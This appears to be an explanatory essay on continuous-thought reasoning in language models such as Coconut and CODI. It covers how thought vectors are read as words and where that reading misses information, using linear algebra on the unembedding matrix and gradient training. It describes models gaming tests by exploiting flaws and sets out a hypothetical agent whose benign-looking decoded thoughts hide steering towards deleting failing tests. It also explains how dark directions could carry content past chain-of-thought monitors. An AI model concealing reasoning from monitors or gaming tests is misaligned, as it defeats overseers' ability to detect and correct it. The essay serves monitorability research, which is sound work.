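# Hidden information in continuous thoughts: what a reasoning vector can carry beyond the tokens it decodes to

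## How a model reasons in vectors, and how those vectors are read as words

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It does better on problems too hard to answer in one go if it first writes out its working, called a chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this text to a scratchpad, where the model writes down an intermediate result that becomes input for the next step. People and monitoring programs can also read the text to see how the model reached its answer and whether its reasoning was leading to something harmful.

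Some newer research models reason without writing out their steps. Instead, each step passes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, directly to the next. This vector is called a continuous thought. The method can be faster, since a few vectors can replace a paragraph of written reasoning, and researchers hope it also frees reasoning from the limits of language. They can roughly translate a continuous thought back into words, and the result often looks sensible. But the translation leaves out part of the vector, and the missing part may matter.

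### One step of written reasoning

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers and punctuation marks. The full list of tokens is its vocabulary. GPT-2, the small 2019 model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For every token the model stores a vector of d numbers, called the token's embedding, and text enters the network only as these embeddings. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768.

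Suppose the text so far ends in "10 × 3 =". The network looks up the embedding of each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and the ones before it, then adds the update to the vector there. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, and it always has d numbers. By the top layer, the hidden state at the last position represents a guess about what follows more than it represents "=".

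Turning the guess into a token takes one multiplication. The model has an unembedding matrix W, with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the final hidden state h gives one score per token, z = Wh, and these scores are the logits. The logit for "30" is large when h points in roughly the direction of the row for "30". A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

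p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

Finally, the model samples a token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "30", it appends that token to the text, looks up the token's embedding, and starts again.

The draw discards a great deal. The next step takes in the same embedding of "30" whether the model gave that token a probability of 0.99 or 0.4. A choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most about 15.6 bits, while 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each occupy 12,288. (The second figure is storage, and no network could make reliable use of all of it.)

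The loss is less drastic than those figures suggest, because the model keeps intermediate results from earlier positions in memory and later positions can use them. But a layer can use only what the layers below it computed at those positions. The top layer's results can return to the bottom of the stack only through the sampled token, so a long enough chain of serial reasoning has to pass through the written text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, bases much of its argument on this constraint.

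### Coconut and CODI

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. Instead of drawing a token and using its embedding as the next input, the model uses its final hidden state h, which is already normalized to keep its numbers from getting too large. A marker token after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back. On arithmetic problems, the researchers fixed the number of vectors between the markers at six.

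Training proceeds in stages, starting with ordinary written solutions. The trainers then replace the first written step of every solution with continuous thoughts, two per step for arithmetic, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. Next they replace the first two steps, and so on until only the answer is left in words. The stages are essential. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-2 trained this way scored 34.1%, but a version trained directly on the last stage scored 14.4%, no better than a model that answers without reasoning (16.5%). A model that reasons in writing scored 42.9%.

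Coconut's training loss counts errors only in the text that comes after the thoughts. Hao and colleagues point out that this objective trains a thought to help predict that text, not to compress the sentence it replaced. So any sensible word a thought decodes to is a by-product of the training.

A single vector may also decode to several words. In a logic puzzle with four possible first moves, the researchers made the model switch back to language after one thought and found its probability spread over the candidates, with the favourite at only 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a continuation of a different candidate. They concluded that one vector can hold a superposition of several possible next steps. That interpretation is in some doubt because Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that Coconut models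 give almost the same answers to such puzzles with no thoughts.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept the idea of feeding vectors back and changed the training. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another. Here a single model imitates itself, playing two roles on every problem. As teacher, it learns to produce a correct written solution and the answer. As student, it gets only the question, generates six continuous thoughts, and then answers. The training aligns the two at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", by penalizing the absolute difference between the student's hidden state and the teacher's in every layer. The teacher's side of the comparison stays fixed, so that the student moves towards the teacher and never the reverse. The full loss is a weighted sum:

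L = α · (teacher's text error) + β · (student's answer error) + γ · (distance at the colon)

Removing the distance term hurt accuracy most, lowering GPT-2's score on GSM8k from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also cut the last step from the teacher's written solution. Otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step, and its hidden state at the colon would contain little reasoning worth imitating. Leaving the step in lowered accuracy to 31.7%. The full method nearly matched written reasoning, which scored 44.1%.

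CODI also places a small two-layer network, followed by a normalization, between the output of one thought and the input of the next. As a result, the vector people decode is different from the one the next step takes in. Removing the network lowers accuracy by only about a point. The network cannot add information that the hidden state lacked, but it could enlarge some part of the hidden state that barely affects the logits.

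*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. It feeds back a soft token, Σ p(k)·e(k), which is the average of the token embeddings e(k) weighted by the model's next-token probabilities p(k). A soft token is always a blend of known embeddings, whereas a thought in Coconut or CODI can be any vector the network produces.

### Reading a thought as words

Coconut draws no token while it is producing thoughts, but a researcher can still use its unembedding matrix, W, to read a thought as words. This method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. The researcher records the final hidden state at the thought's position, applies the model's own last normalization, and multiplies by W, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. These are the same steps the model takes when it writes a word, except that no token is drawn. The reading is the five or ten tokens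 with the highest logits. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) applies the same method to CODI, with a small constant added for each token and a softmax at the end to get probabilities.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example from a Coconut version of GPT-2. The model is asked how long Carmen spends solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus if each crossword takes her 10 minutes and each sudoku takes 5. The written solution would be 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The thoughts project to the following tokens, where "answer mark" stands for the three hash signs that the model prints before an answer.

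| Vector | Top token | Others in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| First thought | answer mark | 3, 10, 30 |
| Second thought | 30 | 20, 300 |
| Third thought | end-of-text marker | whereas, plus |
| Fourth thought | answer mark | 5, 8, 20 |
| Fifth thought | 40 | 44, 4 |
| Sixth thought | answer mark | 30, 332 |
| Output after the sixth thought | 70 | 74, 370 |

The decoded tokens include the steps of the calculation, even though no one trained the vectors to be readable. The factors 3 and 10 appear just before their product, 5 and 8 appear just before theirs, and the total comes last. Many unrelated tokens also appear, such as "whereas" and 332, but a reader skips them because the sum is already familiar. That familiarity does not explain the whole pattern, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered a correct solution this way for 65% to 93% of the problems that their models got right, far more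 often than they found solutions taken from other problems.

According to the interpretability survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the main assumption behind vocabulary projection is that the vector lies in the same space as the output vocabulary, with the same axes. Training enforces this at every word for the last hidden state of an ordinary model, but nothing enforces it at Coconut's thought positions. The alignment presumably survives because Coconut learns to write out its steps before it learns to skip them, and because CODI trains on written solutions throughout. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the method may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors during their original training, when they have less language to imitate.

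Model size may also affect how well thoughts can be read as words. The models in these experiments have between 124 million and about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Small models usually use one matrix both as the embedding table and as W, so projecting a thought through W amounts to comparing it with each token's embedding. Zhang and colleagues note that models above roughly 7 billion parameters tend to keep two separate matrices. In such a model, a vector can work well as an input without resembling any token's vector in the output matrix.

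### What the reader gets and what the next step gets

In written reasoning, the reader and the model's next step get the same token. With a continuous thought, the reader gets a short list of tokens, while the next step gets the whole vector or, in CODI, a transformed version of it. For three of the four arithmetic models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied, the top ten tokens typically account for at least 90% of the probability. That percentage describes the readout and is little indication of how much of the vector the tokens capture. It leaves open whether two thoughts can decode to the same ten tokens in the same order yet affect the model's later steps differently, and whether this happens in practice.

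The answer matters most to people who monitor written reasoning for safety. Korbak and colleagues describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block or review the action. Such monitors have caught real misbehaviour, because models that exploit flaws in their tests have often written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. The position paper gives two reasons why monitoring works. A model has to reason in text on hard tasks because it has no other lasting working memory, and it may tend to do so on easier tasks even when it doesn't have to. A model with continuous thoughts has another working memory, so it no longer has to reason in text, and it may also lose the tendency to do so.

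Korbak and colleagues therefore list reasoning in vectors among the things that could destroy monitorability, along with heavier reinforcement learning and training that rewards a chain of thought for looking good. They ask developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them before adopting a new architecture. They also acknowledge that harmful reasoning can take place in the hidden states while the text looks harmless, so continuous thoughts should be compared with an imperfect written record.

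*On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) calls legible reasoning perhaps the best tool available for understanding these models. In a reply, the commenter nostalgebraist doubted that vector reasoning threatens legibility so directly, arguing that a developer who adds it need not cut back on text. Nostalgebraist suggested that the two may work best together, and that the important question is how much the best combination still writes down. Arike answered that, at similar ability, the design that can do less hidden reasoning is still safer.

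The issue has since reached commercial models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor by reading their text as they grow more capable. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (September 2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model runs through its layers repeatedly before writing. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) found some of the position paper's co-authors on each side of the argument that followed.

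This debate often confuses three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a thought has room for hidden content, because distinct thoughts can give nearly the same reading when projected onto the vocabulary. We can settle this by applying linear algebra to the unembedding matrix, without having the model solve any problems. If the claim were false, vocabulary projection could replace reading the text.

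To test whether models use this room, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change only the part of the vector that the reading misses and measure the effect on the output. In Carmen's problem, the thought that prints 30 might also carry a note that the crosswords are finished and the sudokus come next. Such a note would be concealed content, meaning information that affects the model's behaviour but that the stated reading does not show, though there is nothing sinister about it. A monitor would then need further tools, such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a hidden state.

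The most serious claim is that models conceal information in the part of a vector that the decoded tokens don't show, because training favoured keeping it out of those tokens. For example, a coding agent's thoughts might decode to "fix", "bug" and "test" while the rest of the vector steers it towards deleting the tests that fail. This would be close to steganography, which hides a message inside an ordinary-looking one. Showing that a vector has spare capacity, or that a model stores useful information there, is not enough to establish concealment. The evidence would have to show that the decoded tokens mislead, and that training pressure on those tokens caused them to. In that case, harmless-looking tokens would be poor evidence of safety, and training a model to produce them could make the concealment worse.

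## Theory: which parts of a vector the vocabulary projection cannot show

A common explanation of how a thought could contain hidden information is that part of its vector is orthogonal (at right angles) to every token's vector. A token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state h with that token's row of the unembedding matrix W. If some direction v were orthogonal to every row, adding any amount of v to h would leave every logit unchanged, so vocabulary projection would not reveal it.

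This explanation is too strong. In GPT-2, v has only 768 entries but would have to satisfy 50,257 equations, one per token. Normally the only solution is the zero vector, which means W has full rank. A nonzero solution would exist only if all 50,257 rows of W lay in a subspace of fewer than 768 dimensions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) consider this very unlikely in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

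They checked this on six open models while developing a method for inferring a commercial model's width from outside. They sent each model more prompts than it has hidden dimensions, collected the logits for every token, and counted the independent directions in which the logits varied, ignoring variation small enough to be rounding error. For five of the six models, the count was within one of d. The largest was a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters and a d of 8,192.

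The exception was the smallest GPT-2, whose logits varied in about 757 directions instead of 768. That count doesn't show whether W or the hidden states cause the shortfall, but Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, examined W directly and found that it shrinks roughly the last dozen directions almost to zero. A vector could still carry a message in those directions, but in most models any hidden content would have to lie in directions that affect the logits.

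### What the complete logits give away

If W has full rank, anyone who knows W and has the complete output probabilities can work backwards to h. Choose a reference token r and subtract its log-probability from that of another token k. The softmax divides both by the same sum, so the sum cancels:

log p(k) − log p(r) = z(k) − z(r) = (w(k) − w(r)) · h

Here w(k) is the row of W for token k. Each token gives one more linear equation in the d unknown entries of h, so d well-chosen tokens are enough to solve for h. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, for an outsider who doesn't know W and can recover h only up to a linear transformation. In practice they used about 100 more tokens than the theory requires, because some tokens have nearly redundant vectors.

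Even this reader misses the length of the hidden state, because the model's last normalization removes it. The common form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, so a hidden state and its double come out almost the same. A faint trace of the length remains because a tiny constant is added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) describe how normalization puts every hidden state on a sphere and W stretches that sphere into an ellipse. GPT-2 uses an older form, LayerNorm, which first subtracts the vector's mean and so removes one more dimension (Khilar, 2026, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*).

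Coconut feeds back the hidden state after normalization, so neither the vocabulary projection nor the next step receives the vector's original length. The length therefore can't carry hidden information to the next step. In a design that fed back the unnormalized vector, the next step would receive the length, which can't be recovered from the logits.

Adding the same amount c to every logit also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. A trained model may have no direction that does exactly this, since every row of W would need the same dot product with it. But many directions change the logits by a shared amount plus an amount that differs by token, and the shared amount has no effect on the probabilities. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately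 for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) therefore centers each column of W by subtracting its average over the vocabulary before measuring how much a direction matters.

### Three weaker senses of hidden

A researcher who projects a thought onto the vocabulary already has every number in the vector, so information can be hidden only from a particular way of reading those numbers. This could happen in three ways. The projection W may shrink the directions that carry the information so much that the logits hardly change. The information may affect only the logits of tokens below the top five or ten, which the reader doesn't look at. Or it may form a pattern across many logits that no reader knows how to interpret, even with every logit visible.

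To find the directions that W shrinks, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ σ(i) · a(i) v(i)ᵀ, with σ(1) ≥ σ(2) ≥ … ≥ σ(d) ≥ 0

The v(i) are d perpendicular unit vectors in the space of hidden states, and each a(i) is a unit vector of logit changes across the whole vocabulary. Moving h by one unit along v(i) moves the logits along a(i) by a distance σ(i), called a singular value. When σ(i) is small, W nearly erases whatever h holds along v(i).

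Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, gave these directions their name, by analogy with the dark matter of astrophysics, which interacts with light only indirectly. The dark space consists of the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, together with all their combinations. Put those directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V_dark. Every hidden state then splits into two parts at right angles to each other, which Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, define as follows, with slightly different symbols:

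h = h_visible + h_dark, where h_dark = V_dark V_darkᵀ h

Multiplying by V_darkᵀ measures how far h extends along each dark direction, and multiplying by V_dark turns those measurements back into a vector. The visible component is the rest of h. In a model with d = 4,096, the dark space has 205 dimensions.

The 5% cut-off is a convention, and "dark" is often an exaggeration. Xu computed the singular values of ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families and found no sharp drop at the 5% mark. In the bottom band, the average squared singular value was 0.31 to 0.41 of the average over all directions, so a step there typically moves the logits a little over half as far as a step elsewhere. Only the two Qwen models had singular values near zero in the band, two in one model and three in the other. The singular value argument therefore shows that some directions are harder to read than others,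 to a degree that depends on the model, but it doesn't establish that every model has a large, completely dark region.

### Two thoughts with the same reading

A toy model with three hidden dimensions and four tokens illustrates this. Thought A is (3, 1, 5) and thought B is (3, 1, −5), so they differ only in the sign of the third number. They have the same length, and we treat both as already normalized.

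| Token | Row of W | Logit, A | Logit, B | Probability, A | Probability, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0.01) | 6.05 | 5.95 | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| 2 | (0, 2, −0.01) | 1.95 | 2.05 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 3 | (−2, 0, 0.01) | −5.95 | −6.05 | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | (0, −2, −0.01) | −2.05 | −1.95 | 0.03% | 0.04% |

For example, the first logit for A is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 6.05. No logit differs by more than 0.1 between the two thoughts. The four tokens rank in the same order, and their probabilities match to the nearest whole per cent. Someone who could only sample tokens would need thousands of draws to tell A from B.

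The thoughts A and B are still far apart. Suppose the next layer contains a unit that outputs the third number when it is positive and zero otherwise. This unit outputs 5 for A and 0 for B, so everything computed after it can differ.

In this toy model the singular directions are the three coordinates, with singular values of about 2.83, 2.83 and 0.02. W has full rank, but its output is about 140 times less sensitive to the third coordinate than to either of the others. Both thoughts have the same visible component, (3, 1, 0), and their dark components are (0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, −5). The dark component makes up 25/35, or 71%, of each thought's squared length.

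The complete logits still contain the third number. Adding the logits of tokens 1 and 3, subtracting those of tokens 2 and 4, and dividing by 0.04 gives 5 for A and −5 for B. But dividing by such a small number magnifies errors. If each logit could be off by 0.05, the result could be off by 5, so A and B could both come out as 0. In practice, whether a direction is hidden therefore depends on how precisely the reader knows the logits.

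If all four entries in the last column of W were 0.01, the third number would raise or lower every logit by the same 0.05. Because of the softmax exception, A and B would then have exactly the same probabilities, so computing those probabilities more precisely would not distinguish the two thoughts.

The example also depends on the visible component having a clear favourite. If we replace (3, 1) with (2, 2), tokens 1 and 2 are tied and the third number decides between them, so (2, 2, 5) puts token 1 on top and (2, 2, −5) puts token 2 on top. Xu uses the example of milk poured into a "cup" or a "glass" to explain why this is a real concern. The total movement of the logits counts every token equally, including tens of thousands that have no chance. But the prediction depends on the difference between the few plausible tokens, which a small movement can reverse. In the models Xu studied, the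 leading candidates differed along the dark directions several times more than chance would suggest. A message in dark space is therefore most likely to stay hidden when the visible part of the thought is confident, and may show up in the decoded tokens when it isn't.

Normalization can also reveal a dark component. Suppose that before normalization one thought is (3, 1, 5) and another is (3, 1, 0), and that normalization scales both to the same length as A. The first stays the same, while the second becomes roughly (5.6, 1.9, 0), and the probability of token 1 rises from 98.3% to 99.9%. A large dark component thus leaves a smaller visible component after normalization, which makes the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in ordinary models that work this way. These neurons write almost entirely into the directions that W nearly erases, and lower the model's confidence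 with little effect on which token ranks first. Storing information in the sign of a dark component, as in A and B, rather than in its size avoids this side effect.

### Below the top few tokens

A reader who lists only the top ten tokens can miss far more than the dark space. The logits of those tokens depend on at most ten directions of h, given by the matching rows of W. With d = 768, h can therefore change in at least 758 dimensions without affecting any of the ten logits, and none of these dimensions has to be dark. The list does constrain h in these dimensions, because every other token's logit must stay below the tenth. But this gives only an upper bound on the other 50,000 or so logits.

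*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) derives the same limit for multiple-choice questions with four answers. To a first approximation, a change to the hidden state affects the four answers' scores only through the part that lies within a space of at most four dimensions, out of 2,047 to 4,095 available. The paper's experiments support this. Pushing the hidden state in a direction calculated from the answer tokens' rows corrected 80% of the models' wrong answers, while pushes of the same size in random directions changed none of 802.

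The top ten tokens usually hold most of the probability, but the rest can still carry information about the input. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared a model's next-token probabilities before and after. It used one measure that gives most weight to likely tokens and another that counts the bits that change when each probability is stored as a 16-bit number. The first measure can fall to nothing as the text moves on from the replaced word, but many bits continued to differ. Traces of the old word remained, mostly in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never choose.

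They then trained a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities of the next token. Given all 32,000 probabilities from a Llama 2 model, it recovered 27% of prompts word for word. The information was spread thinly over the whole vocabulary. When they kept only the most likely tokens, reconstruction was poor unless they kept nearly the whole list, and a set of the least likely tokens helped only slightly more than a random set of the same size.

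This experiment studied leftover information about the prompt in ordinary models, which can look up that information at the next step anyway. It is evidence that the lower logits carry a good deal of information, but not that a model uses them to send information to its later steps.

### Patterns that no one can interpret

Printing all 50,257 logits instead of the top ten would still not always let a reader recover the message. Suppose a thought encodes "the crosswords are finished" by slightly raising the logits of 300 unrelated tokens and slightly lowering those of 400 others. The logits contain the message, and the directions involved may have ordinary singular values, but the reader can't decode the message without knowing what that pattern of changes means.

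In the prompt experiments, how much could be recovered depended on the reader. When Morris and colleagues gave GPT-4 the top tokens, their probabilities and some worked examples, it recovered none of the prompts exactly. Their own model had only 222 million parameters, but it received the full list of probabilities and was trained on over two million prompts. Nazir and colleagues improved on that model by combining the probabilities from many output steps, and recovered 60% of one set of coding prompts exactly, compared with 8% for the earlier model. A reader with the right training may therefore be able to decode a pattern that looks like noise to another.

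Training a decoder for continuous thoughts is difficult because nobody has a list of true meanings for a model's thoughts. Both groups knew the true prompt for each example, so they could correct their decoders' errors during training. A trained decoder can also make fluent mistakes. In one test, the model from Morris and colleagues had to recover a question about Steinbeck and *Of Mice and Men*. It reproduced the form of the question almost perfectly but made it about Salinger and *The Catcher in the Rye*.

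### What the next step takes in

Content that the vocabulary projection misses matters only if the next step responds to it. Let f be the function the model applies to a thought h before using it as the next input, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of f at h. A small change δ in h changes the logits by Wδ and the next input by about Jδ. Dark space can hold hidden content wherever Wδ is small and Jδ is large.

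In Coconut f does nothing, so the next input changes by exactly δ. A unit step along a dark direction reaches the next step at full size, just as a step along a visible direction does. Taking Llama 3.1 as an example, one reliable plus or minus sign in each of its 205 dark directions would carry 205 bits, whereas a token sampled from its vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry at most about 17. (That is a count of the available room. A real network would have to keep all those signs apart from noise and from its other calculations.)

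The layers' weights then determine what the model does with δ. Each layer multiplies its input by several matrices, some for attention, which brings in information from other positions, and others for the layer's remaining calculations. These matrices are separate from W, and nothing in the design makes them weak in the directions where W is weak. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, a dark component that the first layer does not use can still be present at the tenth.

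Cancedda compared these matrices with W in Llama 2 models by measuring how strongly each one reads or writes along each of W's singular directions. The matrices varied widely, and some attention heads and some other components write mostly into dark space. This rules out the idea that the whole network reads and writes most strongly along the same directions as the unembedding matrix. The analysis covered only the weights, which show what the components can do, so further measurement is needed to establish whether ordinary models make use of dark signals.

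The first layer may partly share the vocabulary projection's insensitivity to dark directions. A small singular value means that the rows of W barely vary along that direction, and in small models such as GPT-2 those rows are also the input embeddings. The first layer of an ordinary GPT-2 has therefore had little training on inputs that vary along dark directions, apart from what the position embeddings add. Coconut starts from such a model, but its training adjusts the layers while thoughts pass through them, and no term in its loss discourages the layers from responding to dark directions.

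The network that Shen and colleagues put between thoughts in CODI gives the model another way to do this, because it makes f a learned function. In the toy example, the network could divide the first two numbers by ten and leave the third alone, turning A into (0.3, 0.1, 5) and B into (0.3, 0.1, −5). After normalization, the third number would make up more than 99% of the squared length of the next input. Projecting A and B would still put token 1 at 98% for both, but the next step would receive two nearly opposite vectors.

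The network could instead suppress the third number, in which case the dark component would have no effect through this route. A singular value decomposition of W can't distinguish these cases, because it contains no information about f. The network is also nonlinear, so J can change from one thought to another. A direction might matter only when the visible part of the thought has a certain value, in which case no single split into used and unused directions would hold for every problem.

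Projecting the network's output instead of its input doesn't solve the problem either. The output is at least the vector that the next step takes in, but the model never multiplies it by W to predict a token. It therefore doesn't have to resemble any particular token's row, as long as the layers above can use it.

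## Theory: why gradient training reaches hidden directions more easily than training on sampled tokens

A thought can carry hidden content only if the model learns in training to write it at one step and use it at a later one. The loss measures the model's errors, and its gradient with respect to a vector lists how fast the loss would change as each entry of that vector changed. Backpropagation computes these gradients backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and an optimizer then adjusts the weights so that the vectors shift in directions that lower the loss. How easily training can shape the part of a thought that its decoded tokens don't reveal therefore depends on how much gradient reaches that part.

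### Through a continuous thought

Let h be the final hidden state at one step, x = f(h) the input to the next step, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to h is Jᵀg, where J is again the matrix of derivatives of f. Its component along a unit direction v is

v · Jᵀg = (Jv) · g

In Coconut, f is the identity, so this is v · g, which does not contain the unembedding matrix W. The gradient does pass through W once, at the position where the model writes the answer. But the layers between the thought and the answer mix directions, so a dark direction of the thought can affect a visible direction of the answer.

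In CODI, f is the small network between thoughts. It scales the gradient by the same factor as the signal, so if it learned to enlarge a dark direction tenfold, the gradient along that direction would also grow tenfold, which would make the direction easier to train further.

Even so, a direction gets a nonzero gradient at a given thought only if a small change to the thought in that direction affects the next step. In the toy model above, thought A was (3, 1, 5), thought B was (3, 1, −5), and a unit in the next layer passed on the third number only when it was positive. Suppose the loss falls by 1 each time the unit's output rises by 1. At A, the third entry of the gradient is −1. At B it is 0, because the unit outputs zero for B and for every thought close to B.

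### Through a sampled token

When the model draws a token y, the next input is the stored embedding e(y). A small change in h shifts the probabilities but does not change the drawn token's embedding. The derivative of the next input with respect to h is therefore zero, and g does not pass back to h through the sampled token.

Reinforcement learning gets around the problem by trial and error. The trainer has the model write several solutions to the same problem, scores them, and raises the probability of the tokens in solutions that scored above average. In REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, the training signal at h is

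R · ∇ log p(y) = R · Wᵀ(1_y − p)

Here R is the solution's score minus the average, p is the list of all token probabilities, and 1_y is a list with a 1 for the drawn token and zeros elsewhere. The formula follows from log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(j)). Its derivative with respect to the logits is 1_y − p, and since z = Wh, the chain rule multiplies this by Wᵀ. Supervised training on text gives the same expression with the correct token in place of the drawn one.

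W turns the singular direction v(i) into σ(i)a(i), so the component of ∇ log p(y) along v(i) is

v(i) · Wᵀ(1_y − p) = σ(i) [a(i) · (1_y − p)]

The vector a(i) has length 1 and 1_y − p has length at most √2, so the component can't exceed √2 σ(i). If the toy model draws token 2 from thought A, the gradient is about (−1.97, 1.97, −0.02), and its dark entry is about a hundredth the size of the other two.

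Xu found that real unembedding matrices typically shrink dark directions by less than half. Xu also found that the most likely tokens differ along those directions, which enlarges the term in brackets and partly offsets the shrinkage. W nearly blocks the gradient only in the few directions where singular values are near zero.

More generally, Wᵀ(1_y − p) depends only on how h affects the probability of the drawn token. It doesn't reflect how the next step could use the rest of h, because the next step never receives the rest. Sampling also gives much coarser feedback. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient at every step of a solution by the same score, whereas backpropagation through a thought calculates how each of its d entries should change.

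Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, report that 95–99% of the gradient's length disappears at the unembedding matrix W, which is different from this shrinkage. They measure the reduction at the logits, where the gradient has one entry per vocabulary token. Most of that gradient corresponds to combinations of logit changes that no change in the hidden state h could produce, so multiplying by Wᵀ removes them. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much gradient reaches the dark directions of h. It is also uncertain whether the reduction does any harm, since the part of the gradient that never reaches h still trains W. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, reduced only the gradient sent back into the layers and could not establish that the natural bottleneck hurts training.

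### Through a soft token

A soft token is x = Eᵀp, where E is the table of token embeddings. The probabilities change smoothly with h, so g can pass back through a soft token. On its way it has to cross the embedding table, the softmax and W:

J = EᵀSW, where S = diag(p) − ppᵀ

S is the matrix of derivatives of the softmax. The component of the gradient along v(i) is now σ(i) [a(i) · SEg], which contains the same small singular value as for a sampled token but also contains g, so it does reflect what the next step needs. Entry k of SEg is p(k) [e(k) · g − x · g]. The training signal for a token's weight therefore depends on how its embedding compares with the current mixture, multiplied by the weight it already has. When one token has nearly all the weight, S is close to zero and hardly any gradient passes through in any direction.

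| What the step passes on | Training signal at h | Part along dark direction v(i) | Effect of a one-unit dark step from thought A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thought (Coconut) | g | v(i) · g | Next input moves by one unit |
| Soft token | WᵀSEg | σ(i) [a(i) · SEg] | 0.03 percentage points of weight move from token 2 to token 1 |
| Sampled token 2 | R · Wᵀ(1_y − p) | R σ(i) [a(i) · (1_y − p)] | Embedding of token 2 stays the same; its log-probability falls by 0.02 |

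If tokens 1 and 2 were tied, the same step would move 0.5 percentage points of weight instead of 0.03. Training with soft tokens therefore reaches dark directions most easily when the model is undecided. In small models that use one matrix for both E and W, the mixture has only a small component along dark directions, so a signal that left one step and entered the next along them would be shrunk twice.

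### The path that attention already provides

An ordinary transformer already passes whole vectors between positions through attention, without sampling or applying W. The loss on a later token therefore sends gradients into earlier hidden states along every direction that attention reads, including dark ones.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether models make much use of this. They considered two explanations. In pre-caching, gradients from later tokens train a position to compute features that are useless for its own prediction but help later ones. In breadcrumbs, the features that help the current prediction also help later ones. They trained models with the gradients to earlier positions cut off, and found clear evidence of pre-caching on an artificial task. On ordinary language, the results for small models fitted breadcrumbs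 better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

A continuous thought adds a path from the last layer at one position to the first layer at the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the paths in an ordinary transformer that don't pass through a written token as going "up" through the layers or "right" to later positions. With continuous thoughts, information can also go down as a vector and then up through all the layers again, as many times as there are thoughts. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so by the time it produces a sixth continuous thought, one chain of computation can have passed through 72 layers without a written token.

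Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation without an interpretable intermediate step, counted in simple operations on one or two numbers. For a transformer with L layers, T tokens and vectors of D numbers, it grows like L(log T + log D). Continuous thoughts multiply this depth by the number of thoughts. The researchers calculated an upper bound of 11,662 operations for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. A thousand continuous thoughts in a model of that depth would raise the bound to more than 11 million.

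This calculation assumes that a thought is not interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is unclear, since the logit lens might make it readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much this assumption matters. It examines a Google model that refines a block of text over up to 48 passes and hands vectors from each pass to the next. If those vectors count as readable, the model's opaque depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If they don't, it is larger by a factor of roughly the number of passes. The amount of opaque computation therefore depends on how much of each vector cannot be read.

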